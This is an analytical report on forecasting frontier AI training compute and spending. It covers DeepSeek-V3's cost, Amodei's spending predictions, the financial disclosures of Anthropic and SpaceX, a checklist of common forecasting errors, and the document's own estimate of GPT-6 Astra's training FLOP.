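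Some listed models probably fall below the threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, twelve lie between 1e25 and 2.2e25 FLOP, which is within the average error of benchmark imputation, and eight of those twelve figures are low-precision. Inflection-2.5, for example, used 40% of GPT-4's compute according to its developer. That comes to 8.4e24 FLOP on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1e25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which had used that much. A higher estimate for GPT-4 could have put Inflection-2.5 over the threshold without this adjustment.

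Reclassification has probably changed the count at 1e26 FLOP too. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning reported two public models above that level. Epoch AI's later list has only one that was available then, Grok 3, since Opus 4 hadn't come out yet. The other was perhaps GPT-4.5, counted before Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP for it.

Incomplete disclosure makes the counts noisy and biases them downward. Models from developers that publish nothing enter the database late or not at all, so a count taken in January 2027 will probably be too low and will rise over the following months as details emerge. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data they fitted for this reason. They also regard their medians as underestimates because the database includes only notable models, though this matters less near the frontier, where few models are missed.

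Neither forecast exactly matches a legal count, because some models over the threshold are never sold in the European Union, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. A fair score in January 2027 would therefore use Epoch AI's definition of a distinct training run and give two counts, one of models with a compute estimate above 1e26 and one that adds the models Epoch AI can't rule out. The April forecast will have missed its interval if the first count is above 38 or the second is below 12. The May forecast is easier to satisfy because its scenarios cover every count from 10 to 80.

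## Forecasts that cheap open models would shrink frontier spending

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, DeepSeek-V3, and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. On some tests the model came close to the best American closed models. Many people concluded that the American companies had been spending far too much and would soon need to spend far less.

### What the $5.6 million covered

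DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 is the cloud cost of the final training run, or 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. At the speed Meta achieved on Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 3.4e24 FLOP, one-eleventh of what Meta's model took. This amount is plausible, since the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model in the same series, is 3.8e24 FLOP, though that estimate probably relies on DeepSeek's own account too. Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of tokens DeepSeek trained it on. Compute is proportional to tokens, so if the true count were twice as high, the cost would be about twice as high too.

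The price excludes experiments, failed runs, salaries and chip purchases. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Amodei thinks that step was probably very cheap, but he gives no figure.

SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips, a mix of H100s and the less capable H800s and H20s. Amodei, who wasn't certain the report was true, estimated that they cost around $1 billion to buy. The V3 run used 2.8 million chip-hours, which that many chips would supply in 56 hours, so it would have taken about 0.6% of a year's capacity. At OpenAI, the final training runs of released models took about 10% of R&D compute in 2024. Either DeepSeek used nearly all its computing for other work, or it had far fewer chips when it developed V3.

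How cheap V3 looks depends on the comparison. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, some 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but that covered a year's work on many models. The gap is smaller between single training runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final run cost "a few $10M's", or 4 to 9 times as much as V3's.

### Two forecasts from January 2025

The expectation of lower spending was most visible after R1's release, when NVIDIA's share price fell by about 17%. Investors were betting that developers would buy fewer chips than planned, or at least that this had become more likely. The fall is hard to score as a forecast because a share price combines expectations about sales, profit margins and export rules, and doesn't specify an amount of compute or a date. One testable version of the view is that the final runs of leading closed models would become smaller or cheaper. Another is that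 the companies' total spending on compute would fall, or at least stop growing.

Amodei's essay, published in late January 2025, is the clearest dated forecast that frontier spending would instead rise. He expected American companies to match DeepSeek's savings and spend them on better models that would each cost billions of dollars to train. He also expected several American companies to have millions of chips in 2026 and 2027, and developers to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

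These predictions are partly plans, because Amodei runs one of the companies whose spending he was forecasting and knew what it intended to buy. This made him better informed than an analyst extrapolating a trend, but it also makes a correct forecast weaker evidence for his reasoning.

### How Amodei reasoned

The argument starts from a scaling curve. In Amodei's round numbers, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

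Better methods and better hardware shift the curve. An improvement that doubles what a dollar buys lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. It also lets a developer that still spends $100 million reach about 66% instead of 60%, since 20 × log10(2) is about 6. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds such improvements, most of them around 1.2-fold, some twofold, and a few tenfold. He guesses that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year.

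By this reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 fits the existing trend of falling training costs. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei's January 2025 essay, so by then a model of the same quality should have cost three to four times less to train. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute. Together, the two factors mean it would be unremarkable for V3 to be up to eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet.

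Whether V3 was on trend depends on how much Sonnet cost to train. The table applies his factor of eight to the three earlier readings of "a few $10M's".

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost | Expected cost of V3 on trend | Sonnet's cost ÷ DeepSeek's $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | 3.6 |
| $30 million | $3.8 million | 5.4 |
| $50 million | $6.3 million | 8.9 |

DeepSeek paid more than the trend predicts on the first two readings, as Amodei claimed, and slightly less on the last. His factor of eight is also on the high side, because it counts the months up to his essay, while DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. Elsewhere in the essay he puts V3 seven to ten months behind the American models. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that interval, or 4.5 to 6.3 after allowing for V3's lower quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million,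 V3 would then be expected to cost $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and DeepSeek's figure is in the middle of that range. "About on trend" is therefore a fair description if one accepts Amodei's judgement of how much worse a competitor's model was.

Amodei argues that companies spend all the savings from cheaper training on better models and then raise their budgets too, because a more capable model is worth so much more. Falling costs alone don't imply this. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of m × C, where C is the developer's spending and m is the useful compute a dollar buys. If m doubles, the most profitable level of spending depends on how a model's value rises with its capability.

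| Value of a better model | Most profitable spending after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra beyond a fixed level of capability | Half as much |
| The same amount for every equal step in capability | Unchanged |
| Proportional to √(m × C), so each step is worth more than the last | Twice as much |

In the last row the developer maximises K√(mC) − C, where K measures how much of the model's value the developer can collect. The best C is K²m/4, which doubles when m doubles. Investors who expected spending to collapse in effect assumed the first row. Amodei assumed something like the last row, which he asserts in his essay without evidence about what customers would pay.

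### Who collects the value

A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay, asked why NVIDIA's projected revenue was so large if frontier models cost only $10 million to $100 million. Much of the answer is that final training runs are only a small part of what companies buy chips for.

A more serious objection is that the company that paid for the research may collect less than its models are worth to customers. Amodei himself says DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. If a competitor can do that with every new model, the original developer has less than a year to earn its money back before the price of that capability drops. In the formula, this lowers K, and spending depends on K squared. If cheap imitation halves what a developer can collect, the most profitable spending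 falls to a quarter, and efficiency has to rise fourfold to restore it. So cheap open models could reduce frontier spending even if better models are worth as much as Amodei thinks.

Anthropic's accounts are a partial test. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, even though open models had kept improving. The share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers rose from 12% to 85%, according to Tom's Hardware. Imitation had evidently not taken away the value of its models by then. But Anthropic also told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and a seller in short supply can hold its prices. The test will be harder once the capacity it has ordered arrives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss in that quarter, a sign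 of strain.

Amodei had commercial and political reasons to make the argument. Anthropic sells closed models and needs investors to believe that training them is profitable. His 2025 essay also defends export controls that would leave Chinese competitors with fewer chips, and he says that defending them was his main goal. The essay describes the spending as limited only by a company's financial resources, which leaves out the risk that demand will grow more slowly than expected. He acknowledged that risk in a podcast in early 2026, when, Hindustan Times reports, he said that a company that bought compute for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold growth instead would go bankrupt.

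### The score on final runs

The forecast of smaller final runs came true once, but for reasons that did not depend on what DeepSeek did. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was short of chips and had found that post-training gave larger gains per dollar. Amodei came closer to the actual cause in his essay. He noted that reinforcement learning was at such an early stage that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought enormous gains, but he did not conclude that a company might therefore temporarily train a smaller model.

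The reduction at OpenAI lasted one generation, since GPT-6 Astra almost certainly used more compute than GPT-4.5. Across the industry, compute kept growing, but more slowly. The largest known run grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in the 19 months between Grok 3 and Astra, if the reported duration of Astra's run is right.

Amodei's forecast that individual models would cost "multi-billion" sums did no better. Astra, the most expensive training run with a published estimate, is put at $540 million to $1 billion, at most half of what he forecast. He may have been right if he meant the whole cost of developing a model, including experiments. His essay separates that cost from the cost of a training run when it discusses DeepSeek, but not when it discusses future models.

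He predicted that several companies would have millions of chips, and at least one is on course to. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion, enough to rent about 1.3 million H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. His prediction about reinforcement learning can't be checked, because no company has said how it divides its training compute.

### The score on total spending

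Spending on compute has risen at every company that has disclosed figures. The table compares the periods with available figures. Each row measures something different, so only the growth within a row is meaningful.

| Company and quantity | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, R&D compute | about $5 billion (2024) | about $9 billion (2025, projected) | 1.8 times |
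| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion (first half of 2025) | $8.95 billion (first half of 2026) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic, serving customers | $1.02 billion (first half of 2025) | $2.38 billion (first half of 2026) | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | $1.20 billion (first half of 2025) | $5.93 billion (first half of 2026) | 4.9 times |
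| SpaceX's AI segment, installed computing power | 0.3 gigawatts (March 2025) | 1.0 gigawatts (March 2026) | 3.3 times |

The OpenAI figures are the least certain. The 2024 number comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents also spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted the reported $1 billion as $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three, its R&D compute spending was $6 billion in 2024 and grew by a factor of 1.5 in 2025. The 2025 figure was also a projection, so actual spending may differ. These uncertainties don't make a decline likely, since the company's compute commitments for 2026 are roughly triple its 2025 budget.

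Anthropic's numbers are better evidence. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The total includes all uses of compute, but serving customers accounts for only about a fifth of the increase. About 70% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Its own use complicates the evidence, because a company whose engineers rely on Claude can spend heavily on running models for them rather than on training.

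A prediction that Anthropic's compute spending after DeepSeek would stay flat was too low by a factor of 3.8, a logarithmic error of −0.58 under the scoring rule used for other forecasts. A prediction that it would halve was too low by a factor of 7.7.

Anthropic's contracts also suggest that frontier spending will grow. In an amendment of 10 November, the company disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about four times the company's annualized spending in the first half of 2026. An agreement with SpaceX's AI business for NVIDIA chips will cost around $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, expected in December. Three months at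 that rate would exceed Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026.

Contracts reflect what a company expects to need, and that expectation may turn out to be wrong. Either party can end the agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after its initial periods expire in early 2027, while the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly binding. Spending could also be lower for a reason that neither side of the January 2025 debate considered. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. If they did, spending could fall short of the plans no matter how valuable better models are.

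Meanwhile, efficiency gains continued. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. As Amodei had predicted, Anthropic's budgets grew in the same months that its models became cheaper. This doesn't prove his explanation, because revenue also grew as more businesses learned to use the models, and budgets might have risen for that reason alone.

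### SpaceX's filing and the cost of Grok

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026 and went public that summer. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed on 1 June, reports results for an AI segment that combines Grok, the data centres and the social network X. The segment's operating loss was $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $2.47 billion, 2.6 times the loss a year earlier. SpaceX attributes the increase to the costs of cloud computing, data centres and employees, and to depreciation of its GPUs. It does not give a training cost for any version of Grok in its discussion of the segment's results.

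The segment's loss is a poor substitute for its costs. Its costs exceeded its loss by the amount of its revenue, which depends on X's advertising and subscriptions. In 2023 the segment lost $3.97 billion, more than twice its 2024 loss, although its installed computing power was close to zero. Large training runs on its own chips therefore didn't cause the 2023 loss.

Still, the segment's loss allows a rough check of one estimate. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. Even if all of that fell in 2025, it was less than 8% of the loss and a smaller share of the segment's costs. The loss is therefore consistent with the estimate, but it would also be consistent with one five times as large.

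The size of the data centres is no better guide. The chips installed at the two Memphis sites, Colossus and Colossus II, had a combined power draw of about 1.0 gigawatt in March 2026. If all were Blackwell GPUs of the kind OpenAI used for Astra, at about 1.9 kilowatts each, there would be some 510,000. Running together at 35% of peak for 90 days, they would deliver about 3.5e27 FLOP. SpaceX said in May 2026 that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, and an analyst might take 3.5e27 FLOP as a ceiling for that model.

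But in the same month SpaceX began renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month after an initial period at a lower fee. At $2 per H100-hour, that pays for about 860,000 H100s, or 340,000 Blackwell GPUs with the same total speed. Two-thirds of the hypothetical fleet would have been rented to a competitor. That share is uncertain because the hourly price may be higher and SpaceX may have installed more chips after March, but the ceiling for Grok 5 could easily be a third of what the size of the site suggests.

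The rental also means the companies' figures can't be added together. From May 2026, the same chips appear in both Anthropic's compute bill and SpaceX's installed capacity, so an industry total that included both would count them twice.

### What a total can say about one run

A company's total spending on compute sets an upper limit on the cost of any single run, but the limit is usually loose.

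In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill minus the cost of serving customers was $6.57 billion, which buys 4.0e27 FLOP at the standard conversion. If Anthropic used 10% of that for the final training runs of released models, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs took 4.0e26 FLOP in total. If it concentrated its compute on one very large model, that model could have taken several times as much. The accounts are therefore consistent with a forecast of either 1e26 or 2e27 FLOP for the largest Claude model trained in that period.

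Accounting periods make the problem worse, because total spending in the months before a model's release may include the cost of a different model and leave out part of the cost of the released one.

The type of spending also matters, because Anthropic rents its chips while SpaceX buys most of its own. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on capital investment in AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. If all of that had bought chips and servers, a 100-day training run on all of them would have used up about a tenth of their value, or $770 million, at Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. Treating the whole investment as the cost of a model would overstate that cost tenfold.

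Cash figures can instead understate spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company "has spent very little money" because it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is what Anthropic spent beyond its revenue, which was about $21 billion in 2025 and the first half of 2026 alone. Revenue covered much of the computing, so training costs could have exceeded $10 billion.

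The limits are also getting looser. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2025 were consistent with a training run up to five times as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4. The payments due in the year to September 2027 would buy about 4.3e28 FLOP at the same prices, and more on newer chips. Unless Anthropic discloses how it divides its compute, a forecast for one of its models in 2027 could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still be consistent with its accounts.

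## How to correct the next forecast, with a worked example

Most of the forecast errors scored so far come from seven faults. Most of these faults push an estimate in a known direction, so an analyst can correct for them before the developer discloses anything.

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Correction | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an industry-wide maximum to one company | The forecast names one company's model, but the growth rate describes the largest runs anywhere | Start from the company's own last known run and its own growth rate | Too high, by 14 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
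| Using an efficiency rate from open models that trail the frontier | The rate describes the cheapest models to match an old score | Use a frontier rate, and add the compute needed to beat the reference model | Too low, by about 2.7 times after one year and 7 times after two |
| Judging by benchmarks the model was not built to win | Different tests imply very different compute, or scores are close to the maximum | Drop saturated tests and check the result against prices or hardware | Either way; 3.6 times too low for GPT-4.5 |
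| Leaving out post-training compute | The model reasons at length, but the estimate counts only pre-training tokens | Estimate the two kinds of training separately and add them | Too low, by 2 times if the two are equal |
| Confusing a final run with a budget | The dollar figure covers a project or a year | Multiply by the share that goes to final runs | Too high, by 1.2 to 4 times for a project and about 10 times for a year's R&D compute |
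| Taking a cluster's size as the size of a run | The chip count describes a site or a whole company | Use the chips and days of the run itself | Too high, by 4 times for OpenAI's Texas site |
| Giving a point without a range | There is one number and no interval | Combine the uncertainty of the inputs | No fixed direction; benchmark imputation misses by 2.2 times on average |

The second row compares a catch-up gain of 16 times a year with a frontier gain of 6 times. Using the catch-up rate of 60 in place of the frontier rate of 6 makes the estimate 10 times too low after one year and 100 times too low after two.

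Errors multiply, so two in opposite directions can cancel. An analyst who starts from the industry's largest run and then divides by a catch-up rate may get the right figure by luck. Each row therefore needs its own check, even when the result looks reasonable.

### Three corrections that need more care

The gap in training compute between the largest run and the best model is wider than most forecasters assumed. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied the compute of the largest run by 56. An estimate of the best model's compute based on that trend would probably have been too high by a factor of about 19 or more. The model with the most compute is often not the best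 one, so a forecaster has to decide which of the two to forecast.

Post-training can cause errors in both directions. If P is pre-training compute and r is the ratio of post-training to pre-training, the total is

training compute = P × (1 + r)

When the ratio of pre-training to post-training was 100 to 1, leaving out post-training made an estimate about 1% too low. If the two become equal (r = 1), an estimate from pre-training tokens alone is half the true figure. An estimate can also err in the other direction if it ignores the capability gains from post-training, which is largely why the projections for GPT-5 were too high.

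Benchmarks are now a poor guide to the compute of the newest models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. Compute estimates based on the index would be almost the same for both models, while estimates based on Terminal-Bench Science would be far higher for Astra. The index would also lead to a higher estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7, than for Astra, regardless of how much compute Anthropic actually used. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6%, so a larger model could hardly score higher. Taking the median over many tests helps only if most of them still separate the models.

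### Grades and missing figures

Since 2025, some analysts have changed how they publish uncertain figures. Epoch AI grades the entries in its list by precision, withholds some figures, and published a ranking for GPT-5 instead of a number. *GPT 6* gives approximate dates for Astra's training but reserves parameter and token counts for institutional clients.

There are good reasons to withhold a speculative number. Readers copy the number and drop the caveat, as happened in the abstract of the Wall Street Journal's article on OpenAI. Other estimates may then build on it, as Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 may have built on its figure for GPT-4.5. For reasoning models such as o1, imputation would have been wrong by an unknown amount.

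But readers who find no figure will look elsewhere and may find a worse one. Nobody can score a missing figure either, so the method's errors stay hidden. Omitting figures also distorts the trend, because the models left out come mostly from the largest and most secretive developers.

A published range avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is wide, but it was enough to separate the model from Grok 3. It is better to publish a range with its inputs and keep it out of any data used to fit trends. A model should go without a figure only when the size of the likely error is unknown. That justified leaving out an imputed figure for o1, but not for Gemini 2.0 Pro, where the likely error could be estimated. Figures sold privately are the least useful because outsiders can't check them or learn from their errors.

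### GPT-6 Astra from the compute trend (own arithmetic)

OpenAI has not published a FLOP count, cost or model size for Astra. Any estimate made now comes after the model's release, but anyone can still check it against the actual figures if OpenAI discloses them. The ranges below are original calculations from published inputs.

Extending the industry trend of 5 times a year from GPT-4 gives 5.6e27 FLOP for September 2026. The first row of the checklist is a warning against applying that rate to one company. OpenAI arguably holds the compute record with Astra, but the trend already overestimated Grok 4.

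OpenAI's own growth is the better guide. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, on the hardware-based estimate, it was about 3.4 times a year, which gives 1.5e27 FLOP for Astra. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's growth was 3 to 10 times. The bottom of that interval gives

2.1e25 × 3^3.47 ≈ 9.5e26 FLOP

The top estimate is 6.2e28 FLOP, far more than the reported cluster could perform. The trend range is therefore 9.5e26 to 5.6e27 FLOP, based on growth of 3 to 5 times a year.

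### GPT-6 Astra from open models (own arithmetic)

An estimate from open models should start from one released in 2026, but the developers of that year's strongest open models do not appear to have published enough to calculate their training compute. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025. The nearest substitute is Trinity Large, the mixture-of-experts model in *ÜberWeb*, which took 1.3e24 FLOP to train. It is a poor reference for Astra because a hundred thousand GPUs of the kind OpenAI used would do that much computation in about four hours. Multiplying by 4.5 for a year of growth gives 5.9e24 FLOP, which would still take Astra's cluster less than a day.

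Llama 3.1 405B is older but was close to the best closed models when it came out. The frontier formula, applied for the 25 months from its release to Astra's, gives

3.8e25 × 4.5^2.1 ≈ 9.1e26 FLOP

The formula's estimate was 3 to 8 times too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, at 9.0e25 FLOP, about 5 times too low for Grok 3. If its error for Astra is no larger in either direction, Astra's true figure is between an eighth of the formula's result and five times that result, or 1.1e26 to 4.6e27 FLOP.

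Open models supply little more than the starting point. Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated the formula's algorithmic gain from the compute of frontier models, so this range is not independent of the trend.

### GPT-6 Astra from its cluster (own arithmetic)

OpenAI had far more chips in 2026 than it used for Astra. According to Epoch AI, Altman expected "well over 1 million GPUs" to be online by the end of 2025, probably a mix of older A100s, H100s and Blackwells. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports a further 3 gigawatts, added while GPT-5.5 was the company's latest model. Using Infobae's figures of 140 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, plus 50% for cooling and other systems, 3 gigawatts could run about a million Blackwell GPUs. Some of that capacity may be contracted but not yet running.

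A million Blackwell GPUs running for seven months would deliver about 1.6e28 FLOP, but that is an upper limit for all of OpenAI. For Astra itself, OpenAI has mentioned only "more than 100,000" GPUs at one site in Texas. Infobae reports that the 400,000 GPUs planned for the next model could fill that site. Assuming Astra used the full site would make the estimate four times too high.

Site ceilings will soon be even less useful. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do over 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month, or about 4.7e27 FLOP.

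The duration of Astra's run is much less certain than its chip count. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that training runs last between two and nine months. *GPT 6* dates the start of Astra's training to about January 2026 and the end of pre-training to about July, which allows at most seven months, or 212 days.

The January start may be wrong. *GPT 6* takes Altman's March remark about training at Abilene to be about GPT-6. But it also records that GPT-5.5 finished training that month, and Quantum Zeitgeist reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, so Altman may have meant GPT-5.5. If Astra's run began only after GPT-5.5 finished, and lasted from April through July, it took 122 days, just above the range of 90 to 120 days that Infobae gives without a source.

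| Input | Low | High | Geometric middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration (days) | 61 | 212 | 113.7 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 38.7% |

With the Blackwell GPU's peak of 2.5e15 FLOP per second in BF16, the middle values give

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.387 × 113.7 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 9.5e26 FLOP

Using the low values for both duration and utilisation gives 4.0e26 FLOP, and using both high values gives 2.3e27. This range is too wide to be a fair interval, because both inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end. If the low and high values are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the two inputs are independent, their uncertainties combine on the logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares. The duration is uncertain by a factor of 1.86 either way and the utilisation by 1.29, which gives a combined factor of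 1.96 and an 80% interval of 4.9e26 to 1.9e27 FLOP.

This calculation could be too low for two reasons. Training in FP8 could double the compute, and "more than 100,000" chips could mean considerably more, although a company with 150,000 would probably have said so. The calculation could also be too high. Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models helped to supervise to a significant degree. If those models ran on the same GPUs, part of the cluster's compute went to running them instead of training Astra.

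### GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's spending (own arithmetic)

OpenAI has reportedly committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. If it spends this evenly, about $33 billion falls in the eight months before Astra's release. At $3 per GPU-hour, the middle of the prices Infobae gives, and 35% of peak speed, $33 billion buys 3.5e28 FLOP. No training run could have exceeded this limit at those prices, but it is too high to be a useful test.

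A tighter figure needs two shares from earlier years. OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025, about $9 billion, was 54% of a total budget of about $17 billion. In 2024, the final runs of released models took about 10% of R&D compute. If both shares held in 2026:

$33 billion × 0.54 × 0.10 ≈ $1.8 billion

$1.8 billion ÷ $3 = 600 million GPU-hours ≈ 1.9e27 FLOP

The $1.8 billion covers all of OpenAI's final runs in those months, including the one for GPT-5.5, which also came from a new pre-training run, so Astra's should cost less. But the 10% share could have risen. Altman said in April that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of models, and the company cancelled its video product, Sora, in part to do so. A run that cost more than $1.8 billion would therefore not be surprising. At the same price per GPU-hour, the middle cluster estimate of 273 million GPU-hours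 would cost about $820 million, less than half that amount.

### The combined interval (own arithmetic)

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trend, 3 to 5 times a year | 9.5e26 | 2.3e27 | 5.6e27 |
| Open models, from Llama 3.1 405B | 1.1e26 | 9.1e26 | 4.6e27 |
| Cluster and duration | 4.9e26 | 9.5e26 | 1.9e27 |
| Spending, at earlier shares | | | 1.9e27 |

All the ranges overlap between 9.5e26 and 1.9e27 FLOP, but that overlap is too narrow to use as the forecast. Its lower end comes from the trend alone, and a company can depart from the trend by training a smaller model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The trend and the open-model formula also share much of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

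The cluster range gets most of the weight because it is the only one based on evidence about Astra itself. The combined estimate is 9.5e26 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 4.9e26 to 1.9e27. The trend suggests the true figure is more likely to be in the upper half of the interval than the lower, but its recent misses were overestimates, so it does not justify raising the central estimate. Even the low end of the interval is about twice the central estimate for GPT-4.5 and almost five times the American threshold of 1e26.

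Uncertainty about the training duration widens this interval most. If OpenAI disclosed a duration of 114 days, the interval would shrink to between 7.4e26 and 1.2e27 FLOP. Learning only the utilisation would barely narrow it, to between 5.1e26 and 1.8e27 FLOP.

A FLOP total for Astra's training would settle the question, provided that OpenAI stated what it counted. Brockman described GPT-5.5 in April as "a new base", but he has not said whether Astra had its own pre-training run. If OpenAI built Astra on GPT-5.5's pre-training run, the total depends on whether it includes that run. A notification to the European Commission would contain such a total, but a report under California's SB 53 would confirm only that the model had passed 1e26 FLOP, which the interval already implies.
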